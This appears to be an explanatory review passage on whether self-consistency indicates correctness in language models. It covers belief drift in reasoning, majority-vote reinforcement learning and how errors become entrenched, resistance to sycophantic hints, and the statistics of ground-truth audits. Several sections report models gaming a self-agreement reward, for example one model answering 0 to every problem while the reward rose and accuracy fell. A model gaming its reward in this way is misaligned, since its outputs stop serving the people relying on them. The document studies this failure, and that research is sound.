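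He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and used GPT-4o to rate the belief expressed at each step. The questions covered forecasts, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for opinions. Each score is for one step of reasoning, and a long chain has many steps. A score of 0.037 means two beliefs 60 points apart move about two points further apart at each step.

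Telling the models to think critically barely helped. But when two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of the 18 scores were negative and none differed significantly from zero.

A model can get a positive score without being stubborn. Suppose that events it first rates at 60% actually happen 80% of the time. Sound reasoning would then usually raise the 60%, giving a positive score while improving the forecasts. Accuracy can separate the two explanations. On the forecasting questions, set-ups with scores further from zero had worse Brier scores. With step-by-step reasoning, a score of zero went with a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, while a score of 0.04 went with a worse one. This makes sound reasoning a less likely explanation for the positive scores on forecasts. The same check isn't possible for opinions, which had the highest scores but have no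 outcomes to compare them with. He and colleagues also did not establish the link between scores and accuracy for the paper decisions. Because the comparison is between set-ups, weak reasoning could be causing both the drift and the bad forecasts.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Training can apply much stronger pressure. Reinforcement learning normally rewards a model for answers that match a key. A majority-vote reward replaces the key with the model's own most common answer:

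1. Take a question without a known answer and sample, say, 20 responses from the model.
2. Treat the most common final answer as the label.
3. Give each response a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Change the model's parameters so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.
5. Repeat with more questions, taking new samples from the changed model.

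Suppose 11 of the 20 responses (55%) give the answer 12 and the other nine give 15. Each response of 12 earns a reward of 1 and each response of 15 earns 0, so the average reward is 0.55. The update makes 12 more likely because its reward is above the average. If every round raised the odds of 12 by a fifth, its share would grow from 55% to 75% after five rounds, 88% after ten and 98% after twenty.

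This calculation is the same whether or not 12 is right. If the correct answer is 15, pressure to match an answer key would have moved the answers toward 15 instead of 12 from the start.

Early in training, either answer can win the majority vote. If the model gives one answer 55% of the time and another 45%, a vote over 16 samples goes to the first answer 56% of the time and to the second 26%, with ties in the remaining 18%. Later, the leading answer wins almost every vote. Once all the samples agree, each response's reward equals the average, so training on that question no longer changes the model. A wrong answer can then change only through updates from other questions.

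### Agreement without accuracy

This training often works at first. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the training raised one Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The survey also gathers many cases in which the training later went wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues warned in 2025 that prolonged training on rewards for matching answers could make performance collapse. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw this collapse in most of the models they tested. One three-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science problems for a while, then collapsed after 500 updates. By update 846 it was answering 0 to every problem. Asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0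 as its final answer. All its samples gave the same answer, so they all got the full reward.

The model had learned to get the reward without answering the question, yet a test of sample agreement would give it a perfect score. This isn't quite an entrenched belief, because the model could still work out the right amount of sucrose.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, traced how such a collapse happens. As accuracy fell, the model gave fewer different final answers in each batch of questions, until it gave the same answer across whole batches. When the researchers changed the training so that rewards affected only the reasoning and not the words of the final answer, the collapse disappeared, even in long runs. Training also stayed stable when a quarter of the usual training signal reached the final answer. With half, accuracy slowly declined, and with three-quarters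 it quickly collapsed. The main danger in these models was therefore learning to write a popular answer without improving the reasoning that should lead to it.

Gupta and Joshi report that in one of Ye and colleagues' runs, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. They also cite *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). In one of that study's majority-vote runs, the share of rewards that matched the answer key fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 updates, while the reward again rose. With large training sets, every reward the study based only on the model's own outputs led to collapse by about 1,000 updates.

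The share of correct rewards can start high even when most majority answers are wrong. In the run that Zuo and colleagues used to introduce the method, 37% of the majority answers were right at first, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a wrong answer wins with three votes out of 16, the right answer has one, and the other 12 responses are all different and wrong. The vote wrongly rewards three responses and fails to reward the right one, but it correctly gives the other 12 a reward of zero, so 75% of the rewards are right. The rewards become less accurate as the model becomes more consistent. If training raises the wrong answer to 14 votes and the other two responses are also wrong, only those two rewards are right, or 13%.

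Agreement can also rise without accuracy collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the AIME 2024 problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but accuracy levelled off at around the time agreement reached its limit. Accuracy rose from 7.5% to 22.1% with majority votes, compared with 62.7% with the true answers. The 62.7% is a generous standard, because that model was tested on the same problems whose answers it had trained on.

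### Right answers that disappear

To detect entrenchment, we need to track individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) did this for majority-vote training in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. In pooled results from three models, accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while the models newly learned only 0.7%. The models were right throughout on another 44.5%, where training mainly made the right answer more frequent.

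The damage varied greatly between models. On the MATH-500 problem set, Llama 3.2 3B got worse on 53.8% of problems and newly learned 0.2%. Qwen3-4B got worse on 0.8% and newly learned 0.4%.

On problems that Llama ended up getting wrong, the right answer received about 58% of the votes at first but almost none by the last third of training. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the right answer can still win, the "extinction window". The right answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the majority answer was still changing often, and in 3.3% once the majority answer stopped changing. Problems that had got worse rarely recovered.

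Some of these figures sound worse than they are. Llama's overall accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1% during the same kind of training. If the right answer had vanished from 53.8% of the problems, accuracy could not have exceeded 46.2%. Assuming both figures describe the same stage of training, many of the problems that got worse must have kept some right answers. Selecting problems that ended badly also guarantees that their average will decline.

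Ye and colleagues provide separate evidence that right answers disappear. They applied majority-vote training to problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition, and measured how often a single response was right and how often at least one of eight was.

| Model | One response right, before | After | At least one of eight right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.5% | 21.1% | 49.4% | 31.3% |
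| Qwen3 1.7B | 20.8% | 28.6% | 56.6% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.4% | 40.7% | 63.9% | 55.4% |

Every model became more accurate on average but stopped solving some problems it had occasionally solved before. This helps a user who asks once, but it makes the model harder for a developer to improve further, because reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

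### Why wrong votes can still teach a model

Voting can do more than make popular answers more popular, because the majority answer can also improve. In Zuo and colleagues' experiments, the majority answer of one Qwen model was right on 66.4% of MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for this improvement that is also the strongest reply to the worry about entrenchment.

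They argue that looking at one question at a time is misleading. Training calculates a gradient for each question, the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the reward. It then adds up the gradients for a batch of questions and makes one change to the parameters, which all questions share. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

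A wrong label therefore does little harm unless the wrong labels on many questions push the model in the same direction. Someone who takes 100 steps in random directions typically ends up about ten steps from the start, compared with 100 if every step goes the same way. If the errors are like random steps and the useful parts of the gradients share a direction, the useful parts will outweigh the errors in a large batch.

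Wilson and colleagues state this as a proposition. Split the majority-vote update into a part that points along the true-label update and a part at right angles to it. Let R be the size of the part at right angles, divided by the size of the true-label update. Then

R² = ε × (sₑ² / s_g²) × [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch, and ε is the share with a wrong majority answer. The typical size of an error is sₑ, and the typical size of a true-label gradient is s_g. The average alignment between errors on different questions is ρₑ, and the average alignment between true-label gradients is ρ_g. For either measure, zero means no shared direction.

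If ρₑ is zero, R shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, however many labels are wrong. If ρₑ is above zero, R never falls below about ε(sₑ/s_g)√(ρₑ/ρ_g), however large the batch is. The table shows R when 30% of the labels are wrong, errors are as large as true gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02.

| Questions in the batch | Errors share no direction (ρₑ = 0) | Errors as aligned as the true gradients (ρₑ = 0.02) |
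|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 2,560 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 |

Wilson and colleagues then measured real gradients in five Qwen and Llama models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, before any of this training. They compared updates by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. For Qwen3-4B, the cosine between a majority-vote update and a true-label update from different questions was 0.600, almost the same as the 0.606 between two true-label updates from different questions. After correcting for the random choice of questions, the researchers estimated that the cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was between 0.997 and 1.013 for all five models. The true value can't exceed 1, so these results are as close to perfect agreement as the method can show.

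The updates helped even when the majority vote was wrong. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, and the combined update made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

Wilson and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of errors matters apart from their number. When they flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the estimated cosine stayed at 1.01. When they flipped the same share by a common rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29. An auditor who knew only the error rate could not have told these two cases apart. When they flipped about 30% by the same rule, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right direction.

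### The limits of cancellation

Updates that match at each step don't guarantee that training ends in the same place. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same questions, first using majority votes as labels and then, in a separate run, using true labels. After 20 updates, the model's majority answer was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems in the first run and 84.5% in the second, up from 74.7% before training. Doubling the number of questions per batch did not close the gap, so something other than random errors within a batch must explain it.

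One possible cause is that errors tend slightly to point in the same direction from one update to the next. Their average cosine was 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true-label updates. Even so, over nine updates the errors grew slightly faster than random steps would have, and a longer run would give them more time to accumulate.

The training experiment was also short and used only one model, from the Qwen family. Qwen models can improve for reasons that have little to do with the labels. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, while rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1. Other model families gained little or got worse. Wilson and colleagues' gradient measurements are therefore better evidence than their training run, because they cover both Qwen and Llama and compare the rewards directly.

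### How both sets of results can be true

The studies mostly looked at different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues followed 20 updates, while the collapses took hundreds. Where the experiments overlap, they largely agree. Lin and colleagues found almost no damage in Qwen3-4B, and a version of the same model improved in Wilson and colleagues' run. In that run, the majority answer changed from wrong to right on about 20% of the hardest held-out problems that had started with a wrong majority, roughly three times the rate expected from resampling alone. Only 4.4% of right majorities turned wrong. After ten updates, the model was also about as likely as a copy trained on true labels to find the right answer at least once in 64 attempts (86.2% against 85.5%), so it wasn't yet losing right answers any faster than the copy.

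Before training, Llama 3.2 3B's majority-vote update pointed in the right direction, with an estimated cosine of 0.997. Yet this was the model that got worse on more than half of the MATH-500 problems in Lin and colleagues' study.

The proposition suggests how that can happen. At the start, a wrong answer to one problem is mostly unrelated to a wrong answer to another, so the errors cancel. But a habit such as answering 0 pushes the model the same way on every question. Once such a habit wins a few votes, each of those votes strengthens it everywhere, and larger batches don't help. Ye and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation, since blocking updates to the final answer prevented the collapse. Nobody in these studies measured how well the errors were aligned just before a collapse, which would test the explanation directly.

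Repeating the same questions should also matter. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up if training keeps returning to them, and Lin and colleagues did train repeatedly on fixed sets of problems. However, *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* reports that small training sets prevent collapse. Both claims can hold if a model trained on only a few questions soon gives the same answer to each one every time, so that the training signal vanishes before a general habit can form. The model would then avoid collapse but keep its wrong answers to those questions.

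This evidence comes mainly from mathematics and science, where wrong answers tend to be specific to a problem. Errors from popular misconceptions are more likely to lean the same way across questions. A model that names Rosa Parks instead of Claudette Colvin might also choose the more famous person on many other history questions, and majority voting would reward that answer each time. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on shared misconceptions, though they did not test this.

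A limited amount of ground truth can prevent much of the damage. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards the majority answer only if a computer can check a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained with true labels. In another study, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Methods that add no outside information can delay collapse, but they can't correct a majority that is reliably wrong.

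### Training a model to ignore hints

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer with and without a user's hint, such as "I think the answer is B", to keep it from abandoning right answers to please people. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), Chua and colleagues used no answer key. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to prompts with a biasing feature as it had responded to the same questions without one. This reduced biased reasoning by 86% on new tasks, and by an average of 37% for kinds of bias that the training did not include.

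Whether such training helps depends on which answer is used as the target. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 50 when users suggest a wrong answer.

| Target of the training | Right without a hint | Right with a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70 | 50 |
| The model's answer without the hint | 70 | 70 |
| The model's answer with the hint | 50 | 50 |

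Either target makes the model perfectly consistent, but using the plain answers as the target removes 20 errors from the hinted answers, while using the hinted answers adds 20 errors to the plain ones.

Even the better target can entrench errors, because the model's plain answers to the other 30 questions are wrong and the training treats them as correct. Suppose users suggest the right answer to those 30 questions, and the untrained model would have accepted 20 of the suggestions. A model that had fully learned to ignore hints would accept none. It would keep naming Rosa Parks even when a user correctly suggested Claudette Colvin. A developer can reduce this problem by training only on questions where the plain answer is known to be right, but this requires an answer key. Making a set of forecasts consistent after the model has produced them raises the same problem of which answer to change,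 although it leaves the model itself unchanged.

### Telling entrenchment from failure to improve

Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 40% of its samples and the same wrong answer in the other 60%. If the figures are unchanged after training, the model has failed to improve. If they are 3% and 97%, the error has become entrenched. The majority answer is wrong in both cases, so a test that scores only the majority answer gives the same result. To distinguish them, researchers have to count the right answers to each question before and after training, with enough samples to detect right answers even when they are rare.

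Researchers also need to know what would have happened without the pressure to agree. They can train a copy of the model on true labels, with the same questions and number of updates, to see which losses in accuracy come from reinforcement learning in general. They can also compare two sets of samples from the model before this training to see on how many questions it would appear to get worse by chance.

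The most direct test is to try to correct the error. Lin and colleagues found that damaged problems rarely recovered, but the model was still training on majority votes, so nothing pushed it toward the right answers. A better test would switch to true labels and count how many updates the trained model and an untouched copy each need to learn the right answer. Lin and colleagues' figures suggest the difference could be large. If the right answer makes up 41.1% of responses, a group of 16 samples will almost certainly include it. At 3.3%, the chance is only 42%. In the remaining groups, every response is wrong and gets the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question even with true labels.

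Researchers can test whether a model's earlier statement in a conversation entrenches an error by giving the same corrective evidence to two copies of the model, only one of which has already stated the wrong answer. If that copy is less likely to accept the correction, its earlier statement helps keep the error in place. If both copies reject the correction equally often, the problem lies in how the model uses evidence, and asking it in a fresh conversation won't help.

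## Designing an audit that uses both kinds of evidence

An auditor needs labelled answers to tell entrenched errors from ordinary ones and to find out how many errors a consistency audit has missed. Labelling a few hundred answers chosen at random is often enough.

### Labelling a sample of each group

Suppose a consistency audit sorts 10,000 answers into 9,000 that are consistent and 1,000 that are not. Experts then label a random sample from each group.

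| | Answers | Labelled | Wrong | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 9,000 | 300 | 18 | 6% | 540 |
| Inconsistent | 1,000 | 100 | 35 | 35% | 350 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 53 | 8.9% | 890 |

The overall error rate is 8.9%, lower than the 13% (53/400) among the labelled answers, because the experts labelled a much larger share of the inconsistent answers than of the consistent ones. About 61% of the estimated errors are in consistent answers, which the consistency audit did not flag.

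The 6% estimate has a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94 / 300), or 1.37 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 3.3% to 8.7%, so the consistent group could contain 300 to 780 errors. For both groups together, the interval is about 630 to 1,150.

Zhang and colleagues recommend labelling such a sample before relying on consistency in a new field. They also suggest publishing the error rate among the consistent answers and the share of all errors that occur in those answers. In this example, the figures would be 6% and 61%.

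The interval is valid only if the experts label a random sample of answers. The answers should also come from different questions. If the 300 labels covered ten rewordings each of 30 questions, most answers to the same question would be right or wrong together, and the sample would provide little more information than 30 labels.

### When the sample contains no errors

If all 300 consistent answers had been right, the formula above would give an interval of zero width, wrongly implying that we knew the error rate exactly. We can instead find the highest error rate that wouldn't make such a sample very unlikely. With an error rate of p, the chance of 300 right answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, if n labels reveal no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). The 9,000 consistent answers could therefore still include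 about 90 errors, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 labels without an error.

The same arithmetic applies when Valentin and colleagues compare programs, but there it gives a limit only on how often a model disagrees with itself, not on how often it is wrong.

### Dividing the labels between the groups

Neyman allocation gives the most precise estimate of the total. It assigns each group a share of the labels proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, which is √(p(1 − p)) for an error rate p. Here those products are 9,000 × 0.237 for the consistent answers and 1,000 × 0.477 for the others, so the best split of 400 labels is 327 and 73.

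| Labels: consistent / inconsistent | 95% margin on the total number of errors |
|---|---|
| 400 from all answers, ignoring the groups | ±279 |
| 360 / 40 (proportional to size) | ±266 |
| 327 / 73 (best) | ±256 |
| 300 / 100 | ±259 |
| 200 / 200 | ±304 |

The auditor doesn't know the error rates in advance, but this matters little as long as the split is sensible. Giving the consistent group very few labels because it looks safe is a mistake, though. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested a similar shortcut on 19 question-answering systems, with 250 labels for each. They grouped the answers by an automatic score and gave fewer labels to groups where the scorer seemed certain. Compared with a proportional split, this halved the mean squared error of the estimate for one system but raised it by 72% for another. The second system's highest-scoring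 group got five labels instead of 25, although people had rejected 23% of its answers. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a proportional split.

An auditor who wants to find and fix errors should divide the labels differently, favoring the inconsistent answers. In the example, labeling 100 inconsistent answers turns up about 35 errors, while labeling 100 of the others turns up only six.

### Combining many cheap scores with a few labels

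Often the auditor also has a cheap score for every answer, such as another model's verdict on whether it is right. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to use such scores without trusting them. Let yᵢ be 1 if an expert finds answer i wrong and 0 otherwise, and let f be the cheap score. With N scored answers and n labelled ones, the estimated error rate is

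θ = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the average score, and the second corrects it by adding the average difference between labels and scores. Suppose a judge model marks 6% of 10,000 answers wrong. On 400 random answers, the experts mark 9% wrong and the judge marks 5.5% wrong. The judge's rate is 3.5 percentage points too low on this sample, so the estimate is 6% plus 3.5 points, or 9.5%. The judge's bias cancels on average, however large it is, because the scores are added once and subtracted once.

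The estimate can still be imprecise. When N is large, its variance is roughly the variance of y − f divided by n, and bad scores can make this larger than the variance from the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the scores by a weight λ, where 0 ignores them and 1 gives the original formula. The best weight is

λ = Cov(y, f) / [(1 + n/N) Var(f)]

With this weight and a very large N, n labels combined with the scores give as precise an estimate as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels.

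We can apply this to consistency by letting f be 1 for an inconsistent answer and 0 for a consistent one. In the worked example, ρ is 0.31, so with the best weight, 400 labels give as precise an estimate as about 441 labels would alone. With λ fixed at 1, they would match only about 273. The gain from the best weight is the same as from splitting the labels in proportion to group size, and doing both would add nothing, because both methods use the same yes-or-no information. Liu and colleagues found much the same with finer scores. After they divided the answers into ten groups by score, even the best linear correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1–5%.

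Better automatic scores reduce the number of human labels needed, but only up to a point. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half the labels. Savings above half were also rare in the paper's experiments. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines the correction with grouping. In a favourable case, this gave 300 human ratings of summaries about the same precision as 600 would have had alone.

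Prediction-powered inference has three main conditions:

- The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers the auditor wants to know about.
- The scorer must not have learned from the same labels that correct it. When labels are too scarce to keep some apart, an auditor can use the method in Zrnic and Candès's *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which trains several scorers and corrects each with labels it hasn't seen.
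- There must be enough labels to estimate λ. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, showed that for normally distributed data, the scores help only if their correlation with the labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2). That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 100. In one of their tests with 20 labels, the usual intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

### Sources of ground truth

All these calculations treat the labels as correct. How reasonable that is depends on where they come from.

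| Source | Cost | Delay | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, such as Lean | High for translating a claim into formal language, low for checking | Usually seconds to hours once a formal proof exists | The formal statement may differ from the intended claim |
| Test suite | Moderate to write, very low to run | Seconds to minutes | It misses untested faults, or expects something the task didn't specify |
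| Resolved event | Low | Until the event, possibly decades | The question was ambiguous, or someone recorded the outcome wrongly |
| Expert label | High for every answer | Hours to weeks | Experts make slips, disagree or share a misconception |

A proof checker almost never accepts an invalid proof, but someone still has to read the statement being proved. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. Test suites can cover few cases. MBPP, one of the coding benchmarks that Valentin and colleagues used, averages only three test inputs per task.

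Even published answer keys contain many mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found wrong labels in fifteen benchmarks. In one question, Jake brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there, but when asked how many he brought, the key gives the answer as nine. *CHIRP* (2025) describes a check of 100 image questions from GQA, nine of which had wrong keys. *KVoiceBench, KOpenAudioBench, and KMMAU* (2026) reports errors in 5.1% of 4,308 answers from seven question sets, with language models confirming the corrections. The error rate was 0.1% for a set of reasoning problems and 13.4% for Web Questions, where some answers were out of date.

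An auditor who knows how often the labels are wrong can correct for it. Suppose the experts in the worked example wrongly reject 2% of right answers but catch every wrong one. The true error rate is then

(measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (0.06 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02)

or about 4.1%, and around six of the 18 apparent errors are the experts' own. An auditor can estimate both rates by having a second panel recheck some of the labels, including some that say "right". *Noisy but Valid* (2026) treats AI judges in a similar way. It estimates a judge's true and false positive rates on a small labelled set, then allows for them when testing a system on a large unlabelled one.

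### Using contradictions to find wrong labels

When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the key is sometimes wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) rechecked every multiple-choice question on which at most one of its models matched the key, and found two errors in the key to a 28-question high-school statistics exam.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys on a much larger scale, using 114 models and about 21,000 questions. For each question, they fitted one curve on which the strongest models always match the key and another on which they never do. They flagged the key if the second curve fitted better. After weighing several strong models' arguments, GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged keys to be wrong or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. But GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other models. Land and Bikel also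 warn that the method can't distinguish a wrong key from a correct one when strong models are drawn to a wrong answer. A person should therefore review a flagged key before anyone changes it.

The flagged share varied with the source of the labels. It was below 1% for multiple-choice versions of two well-known sets of maths problems, 4% for graduate science questions written by experts, 3–12% where unit tests determined the better of two programs, and 10% where two AI judges had to agree. The highest share was 32%, for a set of chat replies in which the worse reply contained deliberately inserted errors. Many of these benchmarks reuse older ones, including their errors, so two answer keys that agree may both contain the same mistake.

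Corrections can also bias a comparison between systems. *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, initially reviewed only some models' rejected answers and found that several fitted the clues. This was unfair to the models whose answers hadn't been reviewed. The models had given 18,866 different rejected answers, too many to check, so the researchers also reviewed every unchecked answer that had occurred at least six times and then rescored every model. Reviewing only rejected answers still can't find wrong answers that the key accepts.

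### Which audit for which purpose

| Purpose | Audit that suffices | Assumption | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding individual faults | Consistency audit, if finding only some of them is acceptable | The answers in each flagged set really can't all be right | Have people review a random sample of the contradictions |
| Ranking systems | Consistency audit for a rough order; labels for close rivals | More consistent systems are also more accurate, and nobody has trained or prompted them just to agree | Label the same random questions for several systems and compare the two rankings |
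| Certifying an error rate | Ground-truth audit of a random sample | The sample matches real use, and label errors are much rarer than the permitted errors | Compare the sample with recent use, and have a second expert recheck some labels |
| Choosing a training signal | Consistency as the reward, with regular ground-truth audits | Agreement still indicates correctness as training changes the model | Track accuracy on labelled questions kept out of training, and stop if it falls while the reward rises |

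To certify an error rate, the auditor should compare the permitted rate with the upper end of the interval. The auditor can't use the sample with 18 errors in 300 to certify a rate below 8%, even though the estimate is 6%, because the interval extends to 8.7%.

Contradictions between two systems can greatly reduce the expert labelling needed to rank them. When both give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questions they answer differently. Suppose systems A and B differ on 800 of 10,000 questions, and experts label a random 200 of those 800. A is right on 90, B on 60 and neither on 50. A's estimated lead is 30/200 × 800, or 120 questions, which is 1.2 percentage points with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. Labelling a random 200 of all 10,000 questions would have given a margin of about 3.4 points, too wide to tell which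 system was better.

An AI judge is a risky replacement for those labels. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge's marks match the truth a share r of the time, its score for a system can be wrong by up to 1 − r in either direction. A judge that is right 95% of the time may therefore misrank two systems unless they differ by more than ten points. More precise estimates for each system don't guarantee a better ranking. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, giving fewer labels to confident groups made estimates more precise for 13 of the 19 systems but identified the best system 97.2% of the time, compared with 99.1% for a proportional split.

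### From easy questions to hard ones

Auditors most want to use consistency tests where labels are hardest to get, so they may have to check the tests against labels for easier questions or shorter-term forecasts. None of the intervals above then apply to the answers that matter, because the labels are no longer a random sample of them.

Zhang and colleagues' counts show how far off an auditor can be when applying the ratio of consistent to inconsistent errors from one set of questions to another. On the introductory exam for financial analysts, 248 errors were consistent and 267 were inconsistent. On FinQA, the set of calculations from financial tables, 271 were consistent and 56 were inconsistent. An auditor who applied the exam's ratio to FinQA would have expected only 52 consistent errors. Using the exam's rate of consistent errors per answer would have been better, but would still have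 predicted only about half of them. The two sets had similar overall error rates, 8% and 9%, so matching them on difficulty would not have revealed the problem.

A difference in the mix of questions is easier to correct. Suppose consistent answers are wrong 3% of the time on factual questions and 10% of the time on calculations. If calculations make up 20% of the easy set and 60% of the hard one, the expected error rate rises from 4.4% to 7.2%. This works only if hard calculations are no more error-prone than easy ones. The auditor can check this by labeling a few answers from the hard set, but a small sample can reveal a large problem without being able to rule out a moderate one. By the rule of three, if 30 hard answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

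An auditor can't yet check long-term forecasts against outcomes, but can compare consistency with accuracy on questions that resolved after a week, a month and a year. If the link weakens as the period grows, there is little reason to rely on it for ten-year forecasts. If it holds steady, that is encouraging, though the auditor is still extrapolating from questions that resolved within a year.

Logical relations can also connect a distant forecast to events that resolve sooner. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance that a country will have ten new nuclear reactors running by 2036, and everyone accepts that this is possible only if construction of all ten has begun by 2030. To be consistent, the model must give the 2030 milestone at least a 70% chance, which the auditor can check immediately. In 2030, the auditor can also check whether the milestone was met. If construction has begun on only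 four reactors, the 2036 event can no longer happen, and the auditor can score that forecast six years early. If all ten are under construction, the auditor still has to wait to see whether they are running by 2036.
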